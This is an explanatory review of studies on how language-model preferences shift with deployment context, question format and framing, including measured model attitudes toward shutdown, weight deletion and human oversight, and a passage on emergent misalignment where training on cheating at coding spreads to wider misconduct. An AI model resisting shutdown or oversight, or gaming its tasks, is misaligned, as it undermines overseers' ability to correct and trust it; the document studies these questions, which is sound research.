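These results are good evidence that situations systematically affect answers, but it is less clear that the model's own priorities change. Each prompt described a persona in the situation, so the model may have been predicting how that person would answer. The distinction matters for predicting the model's behaviour when the prompt describes no such person, though it may not matter much to someone who receives the answer.

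The ranking of values by how easily they change is also uncertain. In Zhang and colleagues' results for two small models, all the shifts in the stimulation score are multiples of 0.125, and those in the power score are close to multiples of one sixth. This suggests that both scores depend on very few questions. Changing a single answer would then change the score a lot, so these two values could seem especially sensitive to context even if the models' answers about them were no less stable than their answers about other values.

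## The same preferences in five deployment contexts

Zhang and colleagues gave the models a persona as well as a situation. A deployment context is the role and setting the prompt gives the model for its work. It can be a milder change because it can give the model a job, such as writing a news article, without telling it to be someone else.

If a model has values of its own, they should stay the same when it is deployed in a different role. In *Utility Engineering*, the best-known case for such values, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue that language models have coherent preferences, and that these become more coherent as models get larger.

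### From choices to utilities

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 chat models on 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting Earth. In each prompt, they described two outcomes, asked which the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always picked "A" counted as indifferent.

Preferences are coherent in this sense if the model can compare any two outcomes and its choices don't run in circles, such as preferring x to y, y to z, and z to x. A model that chose by tossing a coin would produce a circle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. The largest models did so in less than 1%. This rules out random choice, but a model could avoid circles under every prompt and still rank the outcomes differently from one prompt to the next.

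To place all the outcomes on one scale, the researchers fitted a Thurstonian model, a statistical method that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published in 1927. It treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The language model chooses whichever outcome gets the higher draw, so

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a gap of 0 into a probability of 50% and a gap of 1 into 84%.

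Suppose, with invented numbers, that averting a death has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and that receiving $10,000 has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The gap between the means is 0.8 and the combined noise is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1. Since Φ(0.8) is 0.79, the model should choose to avert the death in about 16 of 20 answers. With the same gap and twice the noise, it should do so in about 13 of 20, since Φ(0.4) is 0.66.

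Software adjusts the means and standard deviations to match the observed choices as closely as possible. Mazeika and colleagues then checked how often the fitted utilities predicted choices left out of the fit. Accuracy rose with language model size, which is their main evidence that coherence grows with scale. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) applies the same method to 144 education scenarios and also treats a good fit as a sign of coherent preferences.

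### How an exchange rate follows from utilities

Mazeika and colleagues also asked about different quantities of the same good, such as lives saved in a given country, and fitted a curve to the results:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

N is the quantity, a is how steeply utility rises with it, and b is the utility of one unit. An exchange rate is the quantity of one good that has the same utility as a given quantity of another. If countries X and Y have the same slope a, one life in X is worth M lives in Y when

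M = e^((bX − bY) / a)

With an invented slope of 0.5 and a difference of 1.15 between the two values of b, M is e^2.3, or about 10. The researchers concluded from curves like these that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

Exchange rates depend exponentially on the gap, so a small change in the gap can change the rate a lot. If the combined noise in the example is 1, a gap of 1.15 means the model chooses the life in X about 87% of the time. If another prompt lowered that share to 79%, the gap would be 0.8 and the exchange rate would fall from 10 to 5.

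Mazeika and colleagues did vary the prompts. They translated the questions into six other languages, changed the spelling, wording and option labels, and put the questions after long software engineering logs. The utilities from these versions correlated strongly. But the logs were unrelated to the choices that followed, so that test showed only that irrelevant context makes little difference.

### Choosing as part of a task

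Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, made the choice part of the task. They used five contexts: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay, a vlog script, and a neutral context that contained only the question. They named the context in a line at the start of the prompt and, in a line after the two options, told the model to reason within it. The model could write up to 768 tokens before choosing.

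The study tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, Qwen3-30B-MoE, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Every question was a choice between two options, so disagreement between question formats can't explain the results.

### Preferences between countries

The first experiment followed an audit by Kerche, Zook and Graham, who had concluded that GPT-4o-mini systematically favours the Global North. Trhlik and colleagues compared 15 countries, seven from the Global North and eight from the Global South. Four questions were subjective: which country has better vibes, more beautiful people, cooler people and a more interesting culture. The other two asked which is more democratic and which has a higher life expectancy. Each model answered every question 20 times for each pair of countries, in both orders and all five contexts, for a total of 126,000 prompts per model.

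The researchers compared the choices in every pair of contexts, separately for each model and question. The choices differed to a statistically significant degree in 37% of these 300 comparisons, while chance alone would produce about 5%. The share was 40% for the subjective questions and 31% for the other two questions.

The contexts also changed how strongly the models favoured the Global North. For Llama-3.3-70B on the subjective questions, the table gives the average rank of the Southern countries minus that of the Northern ones. Zero means no difference, and 7.5 means that every Northern country ranked above every Southern one. The last column comes from repeating the experiment with reworded instructions, such as "composing" a Reddit post instead of "writing" one.

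| Context | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.68 | 2.41 |
| News article | 2.61 | 2.75 |
| Reddit post | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| School essay | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| Vlog script | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Most of the Northern advantage disappeared in vlog scripts under both wordings. Compared with their own averages, all five models leaned more towards the Global South in vlog scripts and more towards the Global North in the neutral context. Three of the models, Mistral, Qwen and Claude, leaned towards the Global South on the subjective questions overall.

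Rewording made far less difference than changing the context. In Llama-3.3-70B, a country's rank differed significantly between wordings in 8.9% of comparisons and between contexts in 35.6%. The rewording test was fairly easy, though, because each context had only one rewording, which mostly replaced words with synonyms. Changing the temperature produced about as many significant differences as chance would.

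### How the ranking of outcomes moved

The second experiment reduced Mazeika and colleagues' list to 50 outcomes and added the five contexts. Fifty outcomes make 1,225 pairs. Asking about each pair ten times in each order in each context gave 122,500 votes per model.

The overall ranking hardly changed. The average rank correlation between pairs of contexts was 0.96, where 1 means identical rankings. Nuclear war and mass extinction stayed near the bottom in every model.

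A correlation this high still leaves room for movement. The standard formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the number of places an outcome moves and n is the number of outcomes. With 50 outcomes, ρ is about 0.96 if every outcome moves four places. Trhlik and colleagues found significant changes in 21.9% of their comparisons of a single outcome's rank between two contexts. On average, 60.8% of a model's outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. Mazeika and colleagues' robustness checks also relied on correlations across very different outcomes, so they could have missed changes of this kind.

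The amount of movement depended on the subject. The table gives averages over the five models and all ten pairs of contexts.

| Domain | Number of outcomes | Average change in rank | Significant changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal welfare | 9 | 3.1 places | 34% |
| Human life by region | 14 | 2.9 places | 24% |
| Self-preservation | 4 | 2.7 places | 22% |
| AI agency and power | 6 | 2.7 places | 19% |
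| Money and debt | 11 | 2.1 places | 20% |
| World events | 6 | 1.4 places | 7% |

Trhlik and colleagues argue that context matters most where judgements have the weakest objective basis. The distance between outcomes on the utility scale could also explain much of the pattern. Averting a death in Europe and averting one in South Asia probably have similar utilities, so a small shift can reverse their order, whereas no plausible shift would put nuclear war above a cure for Alzheimer's disease. The researchers acknowledge that their world events lie far apart on the scale.

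The Reddit context differed most from the others. Rank changes were 39% larger between pairs of contexts that included Reddit than between other pairs. In Claude, the Reddit context raised the ranks of owing money and of a crash in the American housing market. The neutral context, which is a bare question, differed second most, so its rankings are a poor estimate of the average across the other contexts.

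### How far exchange rates moved

Trhlik and colleagues needed a common zero to compare utilities between contexts. A Thurstonian model's predictions depend only on the gaps between means, so adding the same number to every mean changes the ratio of two utilities but not the predictions. They fitted each context separately and set the utility of the outcome "no change from the current state" to zero in all five.

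Suppose that, in the neutral context, averting a death has a utility of 2 and receiving $1 million has a utility of 1. Suppose also that the model favors change of any kind more strongly in a Reddit post, so the utilities of the other 49 outcomes all rise by 1 relative to "no change". The two utilities are then 3 and 2, and their ratio falls from 2 to 1.5.

If the researchers had instead standardised each context around its own average, that average would have risen by almost 1 as well. Subtracting it would have returned both outcomes almost exactly to their original values and hidden the model's new attitude towards change. Separate standardisation can also create false shifts. If only the debts became more attractive, they would raise the average, and every other outcome would appear to lose value.

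Something like the first case seems to have happened with Mistral, which strongly disfavoured "no change" in Reddit posts. The common zero shows that shift, but it also makes every ratio in a context depend on the estimate for one outcome.

For each pair of outcomes, the researchers divided one utility by the other in each of the five contexts, ignoring any minus sign. They report that the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest for the median pair. This figure is the mean of the five models' medians.

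| Model | Largest ratio ÷ smallest, median pair of outcomes | Typical shift between two contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.69 | 1.30 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.15 | 1.45 |
| Qwen3-30B-MoE | 2.33 | 1.52 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 2.49 | 1.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.68 | 1.85 |
| Average | 2.47 | 1.55 |

The factor of 2.47 compares the two most extreme of five contexts, so the last column is a better guide to the effect of switching from one context to another. Noise also inflates a comparison of extremes. If sampling error alone put each ratio off by about 20%, the largest of five would typically be about 1.6 times the smallest. Trhlik and colleagues tested rewording and temperature only in the country experiment, so they have no baseline for noise in the exchange rates.

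The shift was also much smaller when the model had to choose without reasoning first, as in Mazeika and colleagues' original method. For Qwen, the factor fell from 2.33 with reasoning to 1.36 without it. (The appendix gives the first figure as 2.47, but that is the average for all five models.) But reasoning doesn't always increase the effect of context. In the country experiment, Llama-3.3-70B had significant differences in 41 of 60 comparisons without reasoning and 22 of 60 with it.

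The two studies also use "exchange rate" for different things. Mazeika and colleagues calculate quantities, such as ten lives for one, while Trhlik and colleagues calculate ratios of utilities. Trhlik and colleagues found that the ratio between the utilities of a human life and a large sum of money varied by a factor of 1.89 across contexts, and they conclude that the monetary equivalent of a life can nearly double.

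That doesn't follow if the utility of money rises with the logarithm of the amount. Suppose that $1 million has a utility of 2 and that each tenfold increase adds 0.5. If the utility of averting a death rises from 2 to 2.5, its ratio to the utility of $1 million rises only from 1 to 1.25, but the equivalent sum rises from $1 million to $10 million. The sums that a model treats as equal to a life may therefore vary far more than 1.89 suggests.

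### Changes in how the models wrote

The contexts changed the models' writing as well as their choices. School essays had the most formal reasoning, while vlog scripts and Reddit posts had five to ten times as many contractions as the neutral context. The models named a winner about halfway through their reasoning in news articles, but in the final third in neutral answers and vlog scripts.

A response mode would combine style and values like this, but the prompt asked for a vlog script, so a change of style was part of the task. Comparing scripts within a single context would be more informative. If the most casually worded vlog scripts also favoured the Global South most often, a hidden variable would probably be affecting both. Trhlik and colleagues have published the reasoning and the votes, so other researchers could check this.

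Context had little effect on the emotional tone of longer texts. The researchers had nine models write about 100 topics in the five contexts and used automatic classifiers to score the texts for emotion and personality. The models' rankings on each trait changed between contexts, but the median difference from a reference text was 0.3 percentage points.

### Coherent preferences that depend on context

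Defenders of coherent preferences can reply that a sensible agent weighs outcomes differently in different roles. A judge can consistently ignore a friend's interests in court and put them first at home. Similarly, a model could have one coherent set of preferences for news articles and another for Reddit posts.

Mazeika and colleagues found something similar when they asked a model to answer as various American politicians. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, and those for Sanders and Donald Trump at 0.13. They treated these as the simulated preferences of different people, so on their reading the results don't contradict their claim about the model's own preferences.

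This reply can explain most of the changes on subjective questions. Trhlik and colleagues chose contexts that don't tell the model to be someone else, but they note that in a vlog script the model writes in the voice of the user who will deliver it. A preference for Brazil's vibes in the script may be the model's prediction of what that user would say. The researchers leave open whether the contexts change the model's preferences or its prediction of what the user expects.

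The reply also assumes that choices are coherent within each context, which is plausible but still needs testing. Trhlik and colleagues report how ranks and ratios differ between contexts, but not how well each context's utilities predict held-out choices. A good test would be whether the Reddit utilities predict held-out Reddit choices well and the neutral utilities predict them much worse.

Different roles can't explain the results for life expectancy, because the country with the higher figure is the same whether the answer appears in an essay or a vlog. Yet 16 of the 50 comparisons on this question showed significant differences. Some of these may be very small, since models answer many such questions almost identically every time, which allows the test to detect slight changes. Even so, they are errors or inconsistencies, not reasonable differences in priorities.

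The reply also narrows the original claim. If preferences belong to a model in a context, the statement that GPT-4o would trade ten American lives for one Japanese life describes its answers to a bare question, and the same rate may not apply when it writes a news article. The second study doesn't show how much that rate would change, because it didn't include GPT-4o and its outcomes involved only one life at a time.

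Larger models are more coherent, but a highly capable model can still be very sensitive to context. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive in both experiments, and the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, was the least. These results don't establish a trend, because they cover only five models, which differ in many ways.

A change in priorities matters to a safety tester even if the model has a good reason for it. In school essays, Claude ranked preventing an AI from copying and modifying itself above preventing one death in a given world region, for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions in vlog scripts and for none in the other three contexts. A tester who used only the neutral prompt would have missed this change, however coherent Claude's neutral answers were.

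## The same preferences measured with five question formats

Trhlik and colleagues changed the deployment context but always asked for a choice between two options. Studies that measured models' preferences with different question formats have reached conflicting conclusions. Mazeika and colleagues used forced choices and found coherent preferences. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) had eight models play a game for points in which one option also brought a consequence, such as shutdown or free time. They found coherent trade-offs in 10.4% of the 48 combinations of model and consequence, and no trade-off in 54.2%.

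These studies also used different models and outcomes, so the format may not explain the conflict. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) changed only the format, keeping the models and outcomes the same. Eight models answered questions about 15 outcomes in five formats, and the full set was repeated five times, for 11,400 questions in total. All the outcomes concern the model itself, such as shutdown, deletion of its weights (the trained parameters), human oversight, repetitive work and memory between conversations. Developers have begun to act on such preferences. Anthropic, for example, has promised to question each model before retiring it and to publish the answers.

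### Five ways to ask about oversight

Hung calls each format, together with its scoring rule, an instrument. The forced choice comes from Mazeika and colleagues and the numeric ramp from Mikaelson and colleagues. The verbal ramp comes from *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, in which Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) tested how nine models weigh points against pain and pleasure. Hung wrote the other two formats, which the table paraphrases.

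| Instrument | How it could ask about human oversight | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | The model reads two descriptions, such as working under oversight and being shut down, and answers "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" | Utility |
| Numeric ramp | The model picks 1, 2 or 3 and earns that many points, but picking 3 also brings a period of oversight rated, for example, 7 out of 10 | Level at which the model stops picking 3 |
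| Verbal ramp | The same game, with the level in words such as "very intense" | Level at which the model stops picking 3 |
| Exchange rate | The model states how much of another outcome is worth a given amount of oversight | Logarithm of the rate |
| Self-prediction | The model predicts which of two outcomes it is about to choose | Utility |

The utilities come from a Thurstonian model, as in Mazeika and colleagues' study.

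Unlike the other formats, the ramps tell the model that its goal is to collect points. A model that always picks 3 may not mind oversight, or it may be following that instruction. When Keeling and colleagues attached no pain or pleasure to any option, all nine models picked 3 in all 50 runs. A forced choice sets no such goal, so its results could differ from a ramp's even if the model had one stable set of preferences.

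The five kinds of score have different units, so Hung standardised each model's scores within each instrument to have the same average and spread. This removes any general tendency of a model to accept everything and leaves only its profile, meaning which outcomes it accepts more or less readily than its own average.

### Refusals depend on the format

Hung first asked each model 50 trial questions and required it to engage with at least half. All eight models passed, but three gave many unusable answers in the main run.

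| Model | Usable answers | Refusals | Malformed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, Gemini, GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek models | 98.5–100% | 0–0.2% | 0–0.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.1% | 0.3% | 8.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.3% | 18.4% | 14.7% |
| Hermes 3 | 37.1% | 1.3% | 54.3% |

The format affected how often the models gave a usable answer. Across all models, 92.3% of answers to the verbal ramp were usable, compared with 71.9% for the exchange rate, where 8.6% were refusals. Claude answered zero to every exchange-rate question that Hung could score, which left no profile to analyse. A zero might mean that the model assigns no value to the outcome or that it is politely refusing to trade.

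Changing one word can affect how often a model refuses. In Keeling and colleagues' verbal ramp, Claude 3 Opus refused to play 2% of the time when the threatened pain was "intense", 14% when it was "very intense" and 78% when it was "extremely intense", but only 8% when it was "excruciating", the strongest level. Whenever the model did play, it avoided the pain by picking 2.

The unusable answers also limited Hung's main analysis, which required a score for every combination of model, instrument, outcome and repeat. Of the 3,000 scores, 158 were missing, so Hung dropped Hermes, Claude and Llama, although Llama was missing only about five of its 375. *Beyond classical metrics* (Rocha, Holbrook and colleagues, 2026) recommends multilevel models for such unbalanced data, and using one might have let Hung keep Llama.

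The loss also weakened a comparison between Llama and Hermes, which share base weights but had different post-training. Their profiles correlated at only 0.05. Hung expected a low correlation if preferences come from post-training, but Hermes gave so few usable answers that its profile may be mostly noise.

### How generalisability theory divides the variation

Generalisability theory is a statistical method for measurements that depend on the tester's choices. As Rocha and colleagues explain, the researcher first names the object of measurement, which is what the scores should describe. The researcher then lists the facets, which are measurement conditions that could have been different. In Hung's study, the object is a model's profile over the 15 outcomes, and the facets are the instrument and the repeat.

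Suppose model A scores 1 for oversight and model B scores −1 in both of two question formats. The difference is due to the models, and a third format would probably show it too. Now suppose the scores are reversed in the second format, so that A gets −1 and B gets 1. Each format shows a clear difference, and repeating the question would confirm it, but the two models have the same average across formats. This is an interaction between model and format. If the scores instead change between repeats of the same question, the variation is residual, or noise.

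Hung estimated how much each source contributes to the total variance in the scores of the five remaining models.

| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.1883 | 17.9% | The ranking that all models and formats share |
| Instrument by outcome | 0.3124 | 29.7% | Changes of format that affect all models' rankings alike |
| Model by outcome | 0.0279 | 2.7% | Differences between models that recur in every format |
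| Model by instrument by outcome | 0.1963 | 18.6% | Differences between models that change with the format |
| Residual | 0.3279 | 31.1% | Differences between repeats |

The main result, which Hung calls instrument dependence, compares the two components that concern differences between models:

instrument dependence = 0.1963 / (0.1963 + 0.0279) = 0.876

So about 88% of the variation between the models' profiles, excluding noise, changes with the question format. This variation recurs when a model answers the same question again, so noise can't explain it.

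### Why more formats help more than more repeats

The generalisability coefficient is the share of variance in a measured profile that would recur with a fresh sample of instruments and repeats. Averaging over several instruments shrinks the error, so the formula divides each error component by the number of conditions it is averaged over:

coefficient = 0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/i + 0.3279/(i × r))

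Here i is the number of instruments and r is the number of repeats per instrument. For five instruments and five repeats, the error terms are 0.0393 and 0.0131, and the coefficient is 0.0279 / 0.0803, or 0.348. For one instrument and one repeat, the coefficient is 0.0279 / 0.5521, or 0.051. A single question asked once is therefore a very poor measure of how a model differs from others.

| Instruments | 1 repeat | 5 repeats | 10 repeats |
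|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.051 | 0.096 | 0.109 |
| 5 | 0.210 | 0.348 | 0.378 |
| 10 | 0.347 | 0.516 | 0.549 |
| 40 | 0.680 | 0.810 | 0.830 |

Adding instruments reduces both error terms, while adding repeats reduces only the residual. With 50 scores per outcome, the coefficient is 0.378 for five instruments with ten repeats each and 0.516 for ten instruments with five repeats each. With five instruments, the coefficient cannot exceed 0.415, even with unlimited repeats.

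Psychologists conventionally ask for a coefficient of at least 0.80 when a measurement will inform a decision about an individual case. Solving the formula for the number of instruments, with five repeats, gives

i = 0.80/0.20 × (0.1963 + 0.3279/5) / 0.0279 = 37.5

or 38 whole instruments. This projection assumes that the other 33 would resemble a random sample from the same population as the first five. Several near-copies of an existing format would add less than the formula predicts, and more precise formats could add more. The figure is best read as a sign that a few extra formats would not be enough.

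*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) applies the same theory to a measurement of a model's internal activity, which researchers obtain by comparing prompts that announce a test with prompts that look like ordinary use. It reports that most of the variance not due to the model came from the interaction between model and prompt. The models ranked differently under different prompts, so averaging over more prompts could improve the comparison, but adding more test items could not.

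### Differences between models and the ranking within a model

Strictly, the coefficient of 0.348 describes how well the differences between one model's ranking of the 15 outcomes and other models' rankings generalise. It leaves out the ranking that all models share and format effects that are the same for every model. Hung also describes it more loosely, as how well "the ranking a model gives the 15 outcomes" generalises.

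Hung's components can also answer the other question. If the aim is to know how one model ranks the outcomes, the shared ranking counts as signal and the instrument-by-outcome component counts as error. The signal is then 0.1883 + 0.0279, or 0.2162, and the coefficient for five instruments and five repeats is

0.2162 / (0.2162 + (0.3124 + 0.1963)/5 + 0.3279/25) = 0.65

With one instrument and one repeat, it is 0.21. These values are much better than 0.348 and 0.051, but a single format is still a weak basis for a ranking.

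The gap arises because the five models have similar profiles (correlations of 0.62 to 0.95 when averaged over the instruments), which left little difference to detect. Rocha and colleagues describe a similar problem in psychology, the reliability paradox, in which a task can produce a strong effect in nearly everyone and still be poor at telling people apart. A low coefficient for differences between models therefore doesn't mean that each model's answers are arbitrary.

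### Comparison with simulated data

To check whether the analysis would give a high instrument dependence regardless of the data, Hung simulated 200 studies of the same size in which each model had one fixed profile that determined its scores in every format. Any instrument dependence in these data had to come from the method. The average was 0.278, the 95th percentile was 0.365 and the highest value was 0.442, all far below the measured 0.876.

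The simulated figures are above zero because the formats differ in precision. A ramp with only a few levels, for example, gives a coarser score than a set of pairwise choices. Hung doesn't report how similar the simulated models' profiles were. If they differed more than the real models' profiles did, the simulation would have contained more signal, and its instrument dependence would have been too low for a fair comparison. The gap between 0.442 and 0.876 is large enough to absorb some error of this kind, but a simulation with profiles as similar as the real ones would be a stricter test.

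### Which formats agree

Hung averaged the scores of all eight models and correlated each pair of instruments across the 15 outcomes. Forced choice and self-prediction correlated at 0.99, and the two ramps at 0.86. But forced choice correlated at 0.01 with the numeric ramp and at −0.29 with the verbal ramp. With only 15 outcomes, a correlation has to be beyond about ±0.51 to be distinguishable from zero, so moderate agreement between the two pairs of instruments remains possible.

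The preferences measured with one format can be consistent with each other and still disagree with those measured with another. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to the forced choices of seven recent models in four subject areas. These utilities averaged 94.4% accuracy in predicting choices left out of the fit. The forced choices therefore fit a consistent ranking, but a points game might produce a different ranking that is just as consistent.

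The negative correlation could partly come from a scoring mistake. When picking 3 brings a cost, a model that keeps picking it at high levels readily accepts the outcome. When picking 2 brings a reward, a model that gives up points at a low level wants the outcome, so lower levels should get higher scores. Hung intended higher scores to mean greater acceptance in every format and therefore expected all ten correlations to be positive. Two were negative, both involving the verbal ramp, and Hung concedes that its scale may be reversed.

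A complete reversal is unlikely, because the verbal ramp would then also disagree with the numeric ramp, unless both had the same error. A mistake could still affect only the favourable outcomes, for which Hung wrote new wording. Hung says that the original study supplied wording only for unfavourable outcomes, but Keeling and colleagues also published a verbal ramp for pleasure, which a repeat of the study could adapt. Even if the sign were wrong throughout, a correlation of 0.29 would be weak, and the numeric ramp's correlation would still be 0.01.

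Other evidence on agreement between formats is mixed. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) asked models about a tax in two ways. When Claude Haiku had to name the highest tax it would accept, its median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650 a year, depending on the scenario. In a referendum format, it voted yes to $3,000 every time, even though the prompt gave a lower income. GPT-4o mini's median maximum never exceeded $1,200, but it voted yes to $3,000 in 87% of cases. Letting Haiku reason before it named a maximum multiplied its answers by 2.8.

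*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* found more agreement when it compared what Claude models said they preferred with what they did in a virtual environment of four rooms. Each room held letters on one theme: the model's favourite topics, coding problems, repetitive tasks or criticism. Stated preferences correlated with behaviour, though more clearly in some models and conditions than in others. Hung planned a behavioural format but did not build it, so the lack of agreement between forced choices and ramps may not extend to behaviour.

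### Which outcomes held up

Hung also calculated a coefficient for each outcome, again for five instruments and five repeats. It measures how consistently the formats distinguished the five models on that outcome.

| Outcome | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Human oversight | 0.894 |
| Criticism | 0.769 |
| Properties of a successor model | 0.746 |
| Engaging work | 0.624 |
| Repetitive work | 0.460 |
| Free time | 0.382 |
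| Shutdown | 0.305 |
| Choosing which aspect of itself to preserve | 0.286 |
| Running as parallel instances | 0.255 |
| Capability restriction | 0.234 |
| Timing of retirement | 0.092 |
| Weight deletion, less computing power, leaving a distressing conversation, memory between conversations | 0 |

The result for oversight means that some models consistently accepted it more readily than others, relative to the other outcomes, not that the models liked it. The result also depends on averaging over all five formats. With one format and five repeats, Hung's components for this outcome give a coefficient of about 0.63.

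If all five models disliked weight deletion equally, the coefficient could be zero even though none of them was indifferent to it, because there would be no difference between them to measure. For weight deletion, however, the interaction between model and instrument was larger than for any other outcome, so the order of the models depended heavily on the question format. A developer trying to find out which of its models most objects to deletion could easily get different answers from different formats.

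### What five models can support

Each of these coefficients is very uncertain because it depends on only five models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) also used five models, testing them on four safety benchmarks with four scaffolds (software through which a model carries out a task). It reports a generalisability coefficient of 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. Hung gives no interval for 0.348 or for the separate outcomes, so the order of the outcomes in the table may partly be due to chance.

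Instrument dependence held up better in Hung's own checks. Removing one instrument at a time left it between 0.813 and 0.934, and removing one model at a time left it between 0.784 and 0.925. Hung kept Gemini in the analysis although 96% of its exchange-rate answers were zero, and standardising such a flat profile magnifies the few nonzero answers. The checks show that neither Gemini nor the exchange-rate format can account for the whole result.

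Hung also removed four outcomes whose levels describe probability, delay, duration or number. Words such as "intense" don't fit these outcomes well, so including them may have exaggerated the disagreement between formats. Without them, instrument dependence fell to 0.777, still well above every simulated value.

Each format had only one wording, so the analysis can't separate the effect of the format from the effect of its wording. Wording was therefore what Rocha and colleagues call a hidden facet, a condition that a study never varies. Deployment context was another, and Trhlik and colleagues had found that exchange rates typically varied by a factor of 2.47 across contexts. Hung used one language and collected all the answers in 102 minutes through one service.

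Hung worked alone in a short research sprint and did not finish everything planned. One unfinished part was a check of whether the low rate of coherence that Mikaelson and colleagues found would recur in a wider range of models, including open-weight and Chinese models they had not tested. The raw answers are available, so others can test different scoring rules without repeating the experiment. The study is good evidence that question format matters a great deal for these five models, but its exact percentages need confirmation with more models and several wordings of each format.

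### Reframing a single format

*The Assistant's Ideal Self* (Yazan, 2026), another project from the same sprint, tested whether a ranking stays the same when only the framing of the question changes, not its format. Yazan asked four models which of two qualities a future update should improve. The 32 qualities came from psychological questionnaires and included honesty, pride and clarity about one's own preferences. Each model compared all 496 pairs in both orders under eight framings, which gave 31,744 answers across the four models.

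In the basic framing, the model chose which of two qualities to improve in itself, with the other left unchanged. Honesty won 84.3% of its comparisons on average, and pride won the fewest, at 9.7%. Yazan then made three changes to this framing, separately and in combination, and measured how much each change alone shifted every quality's win rate in every model.

| Change from the basic framing | Significant shifts, out of 128 |
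|---|---|
| Improving one quality reduces the other | 7 |
| Another AI assistant receives the update | 16 |
| The developers choose | 3 |

Most of the significant shifts occurred when another assistant received the update. Claude Sonnet 5 chose pride in 17.7% of comparisons for itself and 37.1% for another assistant. Gemma 4 31B chose satisfaction with what it is in 8.1% of comparisons for itself and 41.9% for another assistant. These shifts needn't be inconsistent, because the question is now about a different assistant, and a person might also choose different improvements for a colleague than for themselves.

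Yazan concludes that the ranking is largely robust, since only 26 of the 384 tests found a significant shift. That count may overstate the stability. Each win rate comes from 31 pairs, and the smallest significant shift Yazan mentions is 11.3 percentage points, so the tests could easily have missed smaller shifts. A rank correlation between framings would measure more directly how similar the rankings are.

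The order of the options also affected the answers. Among the pairs with a clear winner, swapping the two options changed the winner in 46.2% of cases for Claude Sonnet 5 and 43.8% for Qwen3.8-27B, compared with 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Yazan counted conflicting answers as ties, which pulls win rates towards 50%. The rankings for Claude and Qwen are therefore less precise, and real shifts in them are harder to detect.

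All eight of Yazan's framings asked for a choice between two labelled options, as did both of the formats that agreed almost perfectly in Hung's study. Yazan's result is therefore evidence that preferences are stable across formats of this kind, but Yazan did not test whether honesty would still come first in a points game or an open-ended interview. Yazan proposes a follow-up in which the models have to act on the same trade-offs in tasks.

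## Drift away from the assistant persona in long conversations

Most of the preference tests above used single questions, but in a longer conversation the prompt condition changes with every turn. Researchers use "persona drift" to mean a move away from the Assistant persona during a conversation. Some studies of persona drift have measured a model's internal activity as well as its text, so they give the most direct evidence on whether response modes exist.

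### The persona selection model

In February 2026, Marks and colleagues set out the persona selection model. According to this theory, a model learns many human-like characters in pre-training, and the Assistant is one of them. Post-training refines the Assistant but doesn't change its basic nature. They compare the Assistant to a character in a story and distinguish it from the model that generates the story. In the mixture formula, the characters are the modes, and post-training gives the Assistant most of the weight.

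If the theory is right, the Assistant should resemble helpful people in the pre-training text, and training that changes one behaviour should also change others that the same kind of person would show. Marks and colleagues use this link between behaviours to explain emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault, such as cheating on coding tasks, leads to much wider misconduct. A context that suits another character should also make the model more likely to produce that character.

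Marks and colleagues are confident that the theory explains an important part of how AI assistants behave. They leave open whether post-training also gives a model goals that belong to none of its characters and go beyond producing plausible text. They also leave open whether the theory will become less accurate as developers do more post-training, which increased substantially during 2025.

### How to compute the Assistant Axis

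In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the Assistant persona in the activations of three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Activations are the numbers a model computes while processing each token. Jack Lindsey, one of the researchers, also co-authored the persona selection model.

Lu and colleagues began with 275 roles, from editor and analyst to jester and ghost. For each role, they wrote five system prompts and combined them with the same 240 questions to get 1,200 replies. A language model classified each reply as fully in role, partly in role but still identifying as an AI, or out of role. The researchers discarded the out-of-role replies and averaged the activations over all the tokens in the rest, usually at a middle layer, to get a vector (a list of numbers) for each role. They also collected 1,200 replies to the same questions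 with no system prompt or with a neutral one, such as an instruction for the model to respond as itself.

The Assistant Axis is a difference of means:

axis = average activations of the default Assistant − average of the vectors for fully played roles

A reply's position on the axis is the projection of its activations onto this direction. As an invented example, suppose a model has only two activations. The default Assistant averages (4, 2), and three roles average (1, 3), (0, 2) and (−1, 1). The mean of the roles is (0, 2), and subtracting it from the Assistant's average gives an axis of (4, 0). A reply with activations (3, 7) has a position of 3, because the axis is zero in the second activation, which might represent the topic.

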